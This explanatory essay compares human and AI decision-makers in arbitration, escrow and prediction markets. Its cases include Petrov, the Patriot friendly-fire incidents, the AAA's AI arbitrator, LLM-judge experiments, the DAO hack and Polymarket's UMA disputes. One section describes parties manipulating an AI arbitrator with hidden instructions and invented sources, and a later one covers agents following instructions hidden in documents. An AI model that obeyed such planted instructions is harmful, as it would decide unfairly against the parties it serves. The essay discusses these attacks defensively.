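Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

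Petrov later said he doubted the alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. This is the kind of contextual information that justifies an override. The public account relies heavily on what Petrov and his former commander said years later. Petrov had no power to launch missiles himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

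Twenty years later, people with the last word failed to stop a machine's mistake. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the Tornado's electronic identification had probably failed. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on identifying false alarms. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

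The Patriot crew's authority was close to nominal oversight, in which a person approves decisions but lacks the time, knowledge or power to change the outcome. The crew had little information besides the computer's classification, whereas Petrov had his own reasons to doubt the warning. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot operators needed more control, and that the military needed better ways to identify friendly aircraft and share information about them.

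The board also pointed out that friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the main fighting, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Even if the computer had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, and nearly a third of the apparent missiles would have been friendly aircraft. But a crew that always waited for more information might have let some of the nine real missiles through.

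One case can show that a kind of failure or rescue is possible, but not how common it is. Petrov is famous because he was right, but to know whether officers in his position should overrule warnings, we would also need to know how often they would dismiss a real attack. American officers also recognised false missile warnings in 1979 and 1980, but no one has ever had to judge a warning of a real nuclear missile attack, so an officer who dismissed every warning would have been right just as often.

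The case for leaving nuclear launch decisions to people therefore depends more on the consequences of mistakes than on proof that people have good judgement. A country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate if it waits to see whether the warheads arrive, but it can't call back missiles it launches because of a false alarm.

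## Choosing between human and AI arbitrators

Arbitration is a private alternative to going to court. The parties agree, usually in a contract signed before any dispute arose, to let an arbitrator decide their disputes. They may pick someone who knows the trade, such as an engineer for a dispute about a leaking roof. Courts will enforce the arbitrator's decision, called an award.

An arbitration award is final because the parties agreed that it would be. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, a court can cancel an award if the arbitrator was biased, committed misconduct or exceeded their powers, but it generally can't examine the reasoning, as the law professor David Horton explains in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Some courts also cancel awards for "manifest disregard" of the law. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026),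 the federal appeals court for the western states requires proof that the arbitrator stated the law correctly and then ignored it, so an award can survive an honest misunderstanding of the law.

Limited review of arbitrators' decisions saves time and money, but it leaves more mistakes uncorrected. Suppose judges and arbitrators both decide 10% of cases wrongly. Appeal courts correct 40% of the judges' mistakes without adding any of their own, while none of the arbitrators' mistakes are corrected. Six in 100 court cases then end wrongly, compared with ten in 100 arbitrations. This applies whether the mistakes come from human bias or machine error.

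### Bias among human arbitrators

Experienced arbitrators make the same kinds of error as other people. In *Are Arbitrators Human?* (2016), Rebecca Helm, Andrew Wistrich and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave commercial arbitrators short hypothetical cases and found that describing the same choice as a gain or as a loss changed their answers. Susan Franck and colleagues tested international arbitrators in *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind* (2017) and found signs that irrelevant numbers anchored their estimates of damages. The arbitrators did at least as well as judges in earlier research, so these errors are not a reason to prefer a court. Arbitrators also have more time to think in real cases than when answering a questionnaire.

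The way parties choose arbitrators can add another bias. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) studied two decades of disputes between American investors and their brokers. Both sides receive a randomly generated list of possible arbitrators and can strike out names. Brokerage firms arbitrate often and carefully track arbitrators' past decisions, according to Seru (2023), while a customer may arbitrate once in a lifetime. An earlier version of the research found that arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were 40% more likely to be selected, according to Financial Planning's *Just how fair is FINRA arbitration?*

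Suppose a firm and a customer are given a list of three arbitrators, who would award the customer 20%, 30% and 40% of the claim, and each side can strike one. If both sides know the arbitrators' records, the 30% arbitrator decides the case. If only the firm knows them, it strikes the most generous arbitrator while the customer strikes a name at random, and the customer gets 25% on average. Choosing an arbitrator at random would give the customer an average of 30%.

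*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, the researchers' 2019 summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives a similar estimate that random selection would raise awards by five percentage points, or $40,000 on average. The researchers also found that giving arbitrators a stronger incentive to win work would make matters worse, because an arbitrator who wants more cases has to please the side that keeps records. Firms can gain even when arbitrators are honest, by choosing people who sincerely see cases their way.

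### Misconduct and fraud

A biased arbitrator favours one side, often without knowing it. An arbitrator commits misconduct by breaking the rules, for example by taking a bribe or defying a court. A party commits fraud by deceiving the arbitrators, who may themselves be honest.

The Sulu case involved misconduct by the arbitrator. The heirs of a sultan who signed an 1878 agreement over land in Borneo claimed compensation from Malaysia, which now governs the land. A Madrid court appointed Gonzalo Stampa as arbitrator in 2019, but annulled the appointment in 2021 because Malaysia had not received proper notice. Stampa moved the case to Paris and in 2022 ordered Malaysia to pay about $14.9 billion. A Spanish court convicted him of contempt. In 2023, the Paris Court of Appeal found that the heirs had no usable arbitration agreement, because the 1878 text sent disputes to a British consul whose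 post no longer existed. It annulled the award in 2025.

*Nigeria v P&ID* involved fraud by a party. Process & Industrial Developments (P&ID), a small offshore company, agreed in 2010 to build a gas-processing plant in Nigeria. The plant was never built, and in 2017 arbitrators in London awarded P&ID $6.6 billion for lost profits, which interest later raised to about $11 billion. In 2023 the High Court in London found that P&ID had bribed a Nigerian official, relied on false evidence and kept Nigeria's confidential legal papers during the arbitration. The judge did not find that the arbitrators had taken part in the fraud.

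An AI arbitrator wouldn't have defied the Madrid court for personal gain, though the organisation running it would still have had to obey the order to stop. It would probably have done no better in the P&ID case with the same false evidence. Nigeria found much of the proof after the award, when courts ordered banks to hand over records.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations, launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Both parties have to opt in, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The system learned from examples that experts had labelled and from past construction awards, which numbered more than 1,500 according to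 Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026).

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the process:

1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal sources.
2. The AI summarises each submission, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The AI produces a timeline and a summary of the whole case, and the parties send comments to the human arbitrator.
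4. The AI analyses the main issues, and the human arbitrator edits its list of issues and comments on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award, which the human arbitrator revises, signs and issues.

The parties are a good check on the facts, because each knows its own case and has a reason to correct any mistake that hurts it. But they never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they can't correct its reasoning before the award is final. Only the human arbitrator can do that, but a draft that proposes $80,000 in damages may anchor the arbitrator's judgement.

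The AAA reports that cases finish 20% to 25% faster with its AI arbitrator and cost at least 35% less. It has also projected a larger time saving of 40% to 50%, with a typical case taking 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. These early figures can't come from completed live cases. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it.

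The AAA's page gives no figure for how often the human arbitrator changes the draft. The figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because an arbitrator who changes nothing may have received excellent drafts or may have stopped checking them. A better test would be to have other arbitrators decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the drafts, then compare the decisions.

The AAA had planned to add other industries and larger claims in 2026, but its page still describes a service for construction cases. The AAA has also added the Resolution Simulator, which uses one party's submission to predict how an arbitrator might decide. A party can use it before filing a claim, which may help settle weak cases early.

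### Language models as judges

Giving a language model and human judges the same case provides better evidence of how AI decides. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a language model to repeat an experiment in which 31 American federal judges decided an appeal by a military leader convicted of helping others commit war crimes. The researchers varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction and whether the defendant was remorseful or had mocked the tribunal. The defendant's attitude was supposed to be legally irrelevant.

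When the earlier ruling supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, OpenAI's GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs. In a separate experiment, 91% of law students also upheld it, but only 40% of the judges did. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that contradicted their decisions, which never happened in GPT-4o's 100 runs. However, the judges had only an hour, and the sample was small.

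Sympathy did affect some newer models. Posner and Saran tested four models that could read the full case file, each at two randomness settings. The defendant's attitude made a difference in four of the eight tests, and in one of those the sympathetic defendant did worse. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect at either setting.

The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case, with materials that 61 federal judges had already seen in an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann. A passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, scarring and similar harm in a car crash. The judge had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no cap.

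Half the versions took place in a Wyoming court, which follows a strict rule of applying the law of the state where the crash happened. The others took place in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that to be the state where both people lived.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
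|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Neither the judges nor any of the models favoured the more sympathetic party in this case. GPT-5 made no mistakes in 200 runs, or in a repeat with different instructions. However, the runs covered eight versions of one dispute, so they show that GPT-5 was reliable on this problem but don't show that it would be as reliable on others.

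Older models were sometimes much less consistent. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked models which side should win a series of invented legal disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half the questions when the researchers repeated them word for word, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

Consistency isn't enough, either. GPT-4.1 followed the law every time in South Dakota and never in Wyoming, apparently because it always chose the law of the state where both people lived. In the terms used earlier, this is bias without noise. If an arbitration service relied on such a model, everyone with a Wyoming case would get the same wrong answer, and because courts review arbitration so little, the mistake might last for years.

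### Whether strict rule-following is a merit

The judges may have scored only 52% partly because they have a different idea of what judges are for. Legal formalists want judges to apply the law as it stands. Legal realists point out that judges also consider fairness and the effects of their decisions, and many realists think they should.

The judges in the car-crash experiment seem to have disliked the cap on damages. As the experimenters read the law, it required the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but the judges applied it in 31%. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's strict rule and 17 under South Dakota's looser standard. Posner and Saran doubt that all the South Dakota decisions were mistakes, since the standard lets a judge weigh several connections to each state. If they are right, the gap between the judges and GPT-5 is smaller than it looks.

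A realist could add that the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the experiment. A formalist could reply that the court did so openly and gave reasons that others could challenge. It is hard for a losing party to answer a reason that the judge doesn't state. The judges' opinions in the experiment mostly didn't mention the cap's effect on the passenger. In the war-crimes experiment, none of the judges mentioned sympathy, though it seems to have influenced them.

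Posner and Saran think GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the humans, because it decided like a law student and few people would want students to replace judges. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because students could be better than judges at applying an earlier ruling to a written file and still be worse at questioning witnesses or running a trial. The judges' departures from the law also didn't always seem wise. They upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the earlier ruling went against the conviction, though the sample was small and this may be chance.

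Strict rule-following is easier to defend in arbitration than in court. Legal realists value judges' freedom partly because it helps the law develop, but an arbitration award normally doesn't bind later arbitrators. Two companies that negotiated a contract usually want an arbitrator to apply it, and many legal systems let them ask for a decision based on fairness if they prefer that. The argument is weaker for a customer who clicked "agree" on terms the other side wrote, since strict enforcement then favours that side.

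### Influencing the model through submissions

Parties to a dispute could try to manipulate an AI arbitrator through the documents they submit. They could hide instructions to the model in text that a person wouldn't notice, repeat a weak claim in many documents, invent legal sources, or use phrasing they have found tends to sway the model. Lawyers try to influence human arbitrators too, but a trick that works on one person may fail on the next. If the same model decides thousands of cases, a trick that works once may work in all of them until someone fixes the model.

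A tool like the Resolution Simulator could make this easier by letting a party try several versions of its argument and submit the one that does best. Companies with many disputes would learn the most, much as brokerage firms learn about arbitrators. Random selection wouldn't solve this problem if every case went to the same model.

The organisation running the system can reduce the risk of manipulation by removing hidden text, showing each side exactly what the model read, and checking every legal source against a database. It can also run a case again with the order of the submissions reversed, since a result that changes needs a closer look. The human arbitrator should read the important documents themselves, because a summary may already reflect the manipulation.

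### Whether an arbitrator may hand over the decision

In April 2026, the Superior Court of Quebec cancelled an award because the arbitrator had relied on sources that an AI had invented. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind. A care provider had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from Santé Québec, a public health authority, and the arbitrator had ruled that the claim was too late. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the award cited five sources that did not exist: three court cases, an article and an earlier award.

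The court held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision, but it didn't ban AI. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the court might have upheld the award if the arbitrator had checked the sources or if the false ones had been unimportant. But the false sources were central to the reasoning, so the court treated the failure to check them as handing over the decision.

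Horton doubts that an invented citation would be enough to cancel an award under US law, so an American court might have decided differently. The first American case on the question, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, didn't resolve it. A customer of the games company Valve accused an AAA arbitrator of letting ChatGPT decide his case. The arbitrator had issued a 29-page award over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the final written arguments, according to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*. The customer said that the award contained facts nobody had presented, and that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing.

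Part of the evidence was weak. The customer had asked ChatGPT whether an AI had written the award, and the answer was that one probably had, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025). In December 2025 the federal court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, because the dispute raised no question of federal law and involved less than the required $75,000. The court never decided whether the arbitrator had handed the decision to an AI, or whether that would have been a reason to cancel the award.

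An award that needs to be enforced in another country must also satisfy the New York Convention, the 1958 treaty under which most countries enforce foreign arbitral awards. Akin Gump identifies two possible objections to an AI-drafted award: that it was not "made by arbitrators", as the treaty requires, and that enforcing it would violate a country's public policy. A third possible objection, similar to the ground used in Quebec, is that the procedure differed from the one the parties agreed to. A human signature helps against the first objection, but a court might still ask whether the signer really made the decision.

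Some lawmakers want firmer limits. California's SB 574, which the AAA opposed, generally prohibits arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys arbitrators* (2026) concluded that an early version of the bill would have kept the AAA's AI arbitrator out of California-based cases. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law, which protects agreements to arbitrate.

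It is also unclear whether courts would enforce an award made without a human arbitrator, even if both parties had asked for that. Companies could instead agree in their contract to accept the machine's answer. A court might enforce that promise like any other contract term, but the winner probably couldn't rely on the New York Convention to enforce it abroad.

### Which disputes suit which arrangement

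Having an AI draft the decision and a human sign it works best for small disputes about clear contract terms, where all the evidence is in writing and both sides freely chose the process. A builder owed $20,000 may otherwise drop the claim because arbitration costs too much. If the sum is small enough, the parties might reasonably let the AI decide alone, as long as either can ask for a new decision from a person who hasn't seen the AI's answer.

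A human arbitrator should decide when the outcome depends on which witness is telling the truth, or on a loose standard such as whether someone behaved reasonably. The AI can still build the timeline and check the citations. If the claim is large enough to justify the extra time, a panel of three can reach its own view before reading any AI analysis, then use the analysis to look for points it missed.

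Disputes between a company and its customers or employees need a fairer way of choosing the arbitrator, human or AI. Choosing human arbitrators at random would remove much of the company's advantage. Using an AI arbitrator would avoid selecting a person, but the company may still choose the service that runs it, and a service that depends on companies for business has a reason to keep them happy. The customer should be able to refuse the AI after the dispute begins, and someone independent should publish how often each side wins.

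If one side suspects bribery or forged documents, it needs a court or a panel that can question witnesses. Courts can also order banks and other outsiders to produce records. A faster or more consistent arbitrator won't help much. The investigation should happen before the award, because afterwards the losing side has to persuade a court to reopen a decision that the parties agreed would be final.

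## Deciding who can release money held in escrow

An arbitrator can decide who should get disputed money, but the loser may refuse to pay or have already spent it. Escrow avoids this problem because a third party holds the money or goods until the two sides have met agreed conditions. In a house sale, for example, the buyer pays an escrow agent, who passes the money to the seller once the buyer legally owns the house. If the sale falls through, the agent pays out the money according to the contract.

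An escrow agent has to keep the asset safe and judge whether the condition has been met, and these tasks need different strengths. A bank can keep $300,000 safe but can't tell whether a builder has finished a roof properly. A surveyor can, but may have nowhere safe to keep the money. The parties can therefore leave the money at the bank and tell it to pay when the surveyor signs. The surveyor might still be wrong or corrupt, but couldn't steal the money because the bank holds it.

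| Design | Who keeps the money safe | Who judges the condition | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agent | The agent | The agent | Theft |
| Self-executing contract | Code | Code, using the data it receives | Mistakes in the code or data |
| Two-of-three signatures | Buyer, seller and arbiter | The arbiter, if the others disagree | Collusion |
| Voting panel | Usually code | Paid voters | Votes for the expected winner |

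### A human agent

A human agent takes written instructions from both sides, receives the money, checks the documents and pays it out. Suppose a flood has closed the town hall, so a seller can't get one last certificate. The agent can ring both sides and suggest completing the sale but holding back $2,000 until the certificate arrives. If the two sides disagree, the agent normally keeps the money until they settle or until a court or arbitrator decides.

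An agent with sole control of the money can also steal it. American tax law lets people who sell an investment property postpone the tax if they buy another and an intermediary holds the money in between. Edward Okun bought several of these intermediaries and took about $126 million of their clients' money, which he spent on his other businesses and himself. In 2009 a federal judge sentenced him to 100 years in prison.

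States try to prevent such thefts with licences, bonds and audits. California licenses independent escrow companies and requires them to keep clients' money in separate accounts, have an outside accountant audit them every year, and post a bond that can compensate clients. A licence can keep out people with a criminal record, but an annual audit may discover a theft many months late, and the bond may be too small. A California law that took effect in January 2009 requires intermediaries like Okun's to post $1 million in security, which would have covered less than 1% of what he took. The same law lets an intermediary instead keep the money in an account where withdrawals need the client's written approval as well as its own. This does more to prevent theft, because the intermediary can't take the money alone.

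### A contract that carries itself out

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain so that no single operator can change it. In an escrow contract, the buyer sends money to the program, which pays the seller if it receives certain data before a deadline and otherwise refunds the buyer. Nobody can bribe the program, but it will carry out any mistake in its code. It can't check whether a roof is finished, so it needs an outside source, called an oracle, to supply that fact.

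In spring 2016 The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. Investors could withdraw their share, but the code mistakenly sent the ether before reducing the investor's balance. On 17 June an attacker exploited this mistake with a program that requested another withdrawal each time it received ether, while the balance still showed the original amount. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million.

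The DAO's rules stopped the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about what to do. On 20 July most of them switched to new software that moved the ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it. The rest kept the old version running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, where the theft was not reversed.

Opponents of the reversal pointed out that The DAO's own terms gave the code priority over any description of it, so the attacker had only done what the contract allowed. They also feared that once users had reversed one transaction, governments or powerful investors would press for more reversals. Supporters replied that no investor had meant to agree to this, and that exploiting a bug to take other people's money is theft. They also worried about leaving so much ether with a thief, since The DAO held about a seventh of all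 ether. Nobody had to install the new software, but people who refused ended up with a less valuable currency.

The reversal returned investors' money, but smart contract users can't count on a rescue. In November 2017 a user froze more than 500,000 ether by accidentally disabling code that many Ethereum wallets shared. Ethereum's users never adopted a change to release it.

### Two signatures out of three

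Bitcoin and several other digital currencies allow an account that pays out only when two of three people sign. The buyer, the seller and an arbiter each hold one key, and escrow then works like this:

1. The buyer pays into the account, and the seller sends the goods.
2. If both are satisfied, they sign to pay the seller, and the arbiter does nothing.
3. If they disagree, they send their evidence to the arbiter, who signs with whichever side is right.

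The arbiter can't take the money alone, so a theft like Okun's would need an accomplice. If one of the three loses a key, the other two can still release the money together. But a seller who never sent the goods can offer the arbiter a share of the money, and their two signatures are enough to take it. If the arbiter disappears during a dispute, the money stays in escrow until the buyer and seller agree.

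### Jurors who are paid to agree

Kleros, a service that settles disputes over blockchain contracts, replaces the single arbiter with a panel of jurors. Would-be jurors deposit the service's own cryptocurrency, and those who deposit more are more likely to be selected. The jurors read the evidence and vote, usually between two outcomes. Jurors who vote with the minority lose part of their deposit to those who vote with the majority.

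The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who noticed that people who must match each other's choices without talking often pick whatever stands out. If a courier's records show that a parcel arrived, each juror will expect the others to say so, which makes it profitable to answer truthfully.

But Hochgürtel's *Guessing Is Not Judging* (2026) points out that disputes usually reach a panel because the answer isn't obvious. The answer that stands out may also be wrong, for instance because it fits a common prejudice. Suppose a juror finds a clause on page 40 of a contract that clearly favours the seller, but thinks there is an 80% chance that the other jurors have missed it and will side with the buyer. If jurors gain $10 for voting with the majority and lose $10 for voting against it, this juror would on average lose $6 by voting honestly and gain $6 by voting for the buyer.

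Appeals reduce this problem. The loser can appeal to a larger panel, and Kleros pays the first jurors according to the final result. A juror who expects the appeal panel to read page 40 has a reason to vote honestly.

Hochgürtel also argues that even a correct Kleros decision isn't an arbitral award, because the jurors' task is to predict a vote rather than weigh reasons. If so, courts might refuse to enforce it. This matters less when a smart contract holds the money, since the winner gets paid without going to court. But the loser may have trouble finding a court that will review the decision.

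### The price of a bribe

Suppose an arbiter would lose $50,000 of future income if someone exposed a bribe, and the chance of exposure is 50%. The expected loss is 0.5 × $50,000 = $25,000, so an arbiter who cared only about money would be tempted by any bribe above $25,000. That threshold is the same whether the account holds $30,000 or $30 million.

The sum does matter to the person who pays the bribe. A seller who could wrongly gain $30 million can easily afford $25,000, while a seller with $20,000 at stake has no reason to pay it. Let V be the sum in dispute, a the chance that an appeal reverses a corrupt decision, n the number of arbiters the seller would have to bribe, d the chance of exposure and L what each arbiter would then lose. Bribery doesn't pay if

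V × (1 − a) < n × d × L.

| Arrangement | Total bribe needed | Bribery pays if the sum is above |
|---|---|---|
| One arbiter | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Three arbiters, majority decides | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| One arbiter, 80% chance of reversal on appeal | $25,000 | $125,000 |
| Three arbiters, same appeal | $50,000 | $250,000 |

An arbiter who never holds the money can't steal it, but their signature is worth just as much to a dishonest seller, so these figures stay the same.

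The parties can also limit the sum that depends on any one decision. If a $100,000 building job has five stages, the buyer can put $20,000 into escrow for each. A builder who bribes the arbiter over the first stage gains at most $20,000, and the buyer can then stop the work.

The calculation depends on the accuracy of its estimates. An arbiter who is about to retire may have just $10,000 of future income to lose, and would be tempted by any bribe above $5,000. A deposit that the arbiter forfeits if caught would help, but it would have to be $150,000 for a single arbiter to be safe with $100,000 and no appeal. However, many arbiters would refuse a bribe of any size, and the risk of prison deters others.

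Panels that pay jurors for agreeing have another weakness, which Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described in 2015. Suppose again that jurors gain or lose $10, and that a dishonest seller promises to pay $25 to every juror who votes for the seller, but only if the seller loses.

| Juror's vote | Seller wins | Buyer wins |
|---|---|---|
| For the seller | +$10 | −$10 + $25 = +$15 |
| For the buyer | −$10 | +$10 |

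A juror earns more by voting for the seller, whatever the other jurors do. If they all vote that way for the money, the seller wins and owes them nothing. The scheme fails if enough jurors are honest or doubt the seller's promise to pay, or if an appeal panel reverses the result.

### Disputed bets on Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people bet on events by buying shares that pay $1 if the bet is right and nothing if it is wrong. A smart contract holds the bettors' money in escrow, while holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA settle disputes about what happened.

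In 2025 anyone could propose an outcome on Polymarket by posting a bond, which was $750 in the minerals market below. The outcome stood if nobody challenged it in time. After two challenges, holders of UMA tokens voted in secret, with one vote per token, and those in the minority lost part of their deposit. Polymarket told Barron's that only 0.21% of its markets had led to a UMA vote over a year (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*).

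Traders in one market bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April 2025. No such agreement existed, but between 24 and 25 March the price of "Yes" rose from 9% to 100%, and UMA holders settled the market as "Yes". Trading totalled about $7 million. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) reports that Polymarket admitted the market had settled too soon but refused refunds because it didn't consider this a "market failure". Ukraine and the US signed a deal on 30 April.

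One of the five largest UMA voters, with about 1.3 million tokens, voted "Yes", and many users suspected manipulation. The vote and its size are on public record. The claim that the voter did this for profit is an allegation, since a large vote for a wrong answer doesn't show that the voter had bet on that answer.

The second dispute was about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. In late June he wore a black jacket and matching trousers to a NATO summit, and some news outlets called the outfit a suit. According to PolymarketGuide's *Market Resolution and Response*, about 93% or 94% of the votes went against "Yes" in each of three rounds. The market settled as "No" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading.

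Some bettors again blamed large holders. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, found later that year that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA votes. Even if they had the same share in July and all opposed "Yes", most of the remaining votes also went against "Yes". That doesn't prove the answer was right, because smaller voters lose money by disagreeing with the majority. But unlike the minerals market, this one had no clearly correct answer.

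### Voters with bets of their own

In 2026 journalists used public blockchain records to match UMA voters with their bets. Barron's took a random sample of 50 disputes from a four-month period, according to Devor. In 36 of them, people voted on markets in which they had bets, and every time they voted for the outcome that would pay them. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal found a voter with a direct stake in about one dispute in five. The Journal also linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. The two newspapers looked at different sets of disputes, which may explain some of the gap.

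These are documented conflicts of interest, but they don't show that anyone voted dishonestly. A person who believes the answer is "No" has reason to bet on it and to vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the votes it had identified didn't change any result, and he told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion. A prominent voter known as Scout admitted to regularly voting on his own bets and argued that people without bets know too little to vote well. He may be right about that, but courts don't let a judge with a stake in a case decide it, however well informed. UMA would struggle to enforce a similar rule, because an anonymous voter can bet from a second wallet.

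Polymarket itself can influence a vote. When voters gain by agreeing, an announcement from the platform gives them an obvious answer to agree on. In March 2026, traders bet on whether Trump had spoken to China's president, Xi Jinping, that month. Trump said he had, but Polymarket announced that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters then switched their votes, and the market settled as "No".

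A similar announcement preceded a dispute over Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin in the last week of May 2026 but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Polymarket users had bet on whether the company would sell any by 31 May. Polymarket added a note that later confirmation didn't count, and UMA voters upheld "No". In July, Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

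### Reforms and alternatives

Since August 2025, only approved addresses (initially 37) have been able to propose outcomes, although anyone can still challenge one, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. This should reduce disputes over premature proposals, which are the most common kind. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended with voters deciding it was too early to settle. The minerals market dispute also began with a premature proposal. But the reform doesn't change who votes, and there were already more disputes in 2026 by mid-May than in all of 2025.

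Other platforms don't use token votes. Kalshi, Polymarket's main American rival, settles disputes itself under rules it files with a federal regulator, and Polymarket's own American platform doesn't use UMA. On Hyperliquid, another blockchain platform, the network's operators run software that reads news feeds. That works for a bitcoin price, but a news feed can't easily settle a question of interpretation, such as whether a jacket and trousers count as a suit.

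Liu and colleagues would keep the vote but add two safeguards. The deposits at risk would have to be at least as large as the potential gain from a wrong result. Anyone who disputed the result could post a bond and send the case to a trusted reviewer, who could take the deposits of those who voted wrongly and compensate the bettors. In a simulation with past Polymarket data, 99% of the markets that met the deposit requirement needed less than $500 in payments to attract enough voters, even when checking the facts was expensive.

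This would have helped with the minerals market, where a reviewer could have seen that no agreement existed. It wouldn't have helped much with the suit market, because a reviewer can't fairly punish people for a wrong answer when people disagree about the right one. Liu and colleagues say that such markets need clearer wording from the start. Adding a reviewer also adds another person who could be bribed.

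### An AI intermediary that forgets

Sometimes the asset in escrow is a secret. An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to show it to the buyer, who could then use it without paying. A human expert could assess it for both sides, but would remember it afterwards. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes giving the job to AI agents inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. An exchange could go as follows:

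1. Both sides check a signed statement from the chip that identifies the program it is running.
2. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent inside the sealed area.
3. The agents negotiate a price.
4. If they agree, the buyer pays and receives the invention. If they don't, the program deletes everything.

The agents may make mistakes, so each side sets limits. If the buyer caps the price at $150,000 and the inventor won't accept less than $80,000, even an agent that badly misjudges the invention can agree only to a price between the two. In the paper's model, the arrangement still works under a wide range of such errors.

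Both sides must still trust the chip and its manufacturer. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from sealed areas of Intel and AMD chips with equipment that cost less than $1,000. *NDAI Agreements* models imperfect security and finds that an inventor can safely reveal all of an invention below a certain value, but only part of a more valuable one. This limit is like the cap on sums in escrow, but based on the cost of breaking into the chip instead of the cost of a bribe.

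An agent also needs to know whether it is running inside sealed hardware. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) tests such negotiations with an inventor's agent whose written instructions describe the sealed hardware. A dishonest buyer could give the same instructions to an agent on an ordinary computer, so a separate program should check the chip's statement before the agent receives any secrets.

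Sealed hardware doesn't make the AI's judgement fair or correct. The model may favour one side or follow instructions hidden in the inventor's documents. It can test software it is given, but it can't check whether a parcel arrived. Even if the negotiation fails, a buyer who learns that the agent offered $140,000 can infer that the invention probably works.

Deleting everything also makes an appeal difficult. If the buyer's agent rejects a good invention, nobody can check why. The program could instead keep an encrypted record that opens only with two of three keys, with the inventor, the buyer and an arbiter holding one each. The inventor would then have to trust the arbiter not to open it with the buyer.

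## Holding someone responsible for the decision

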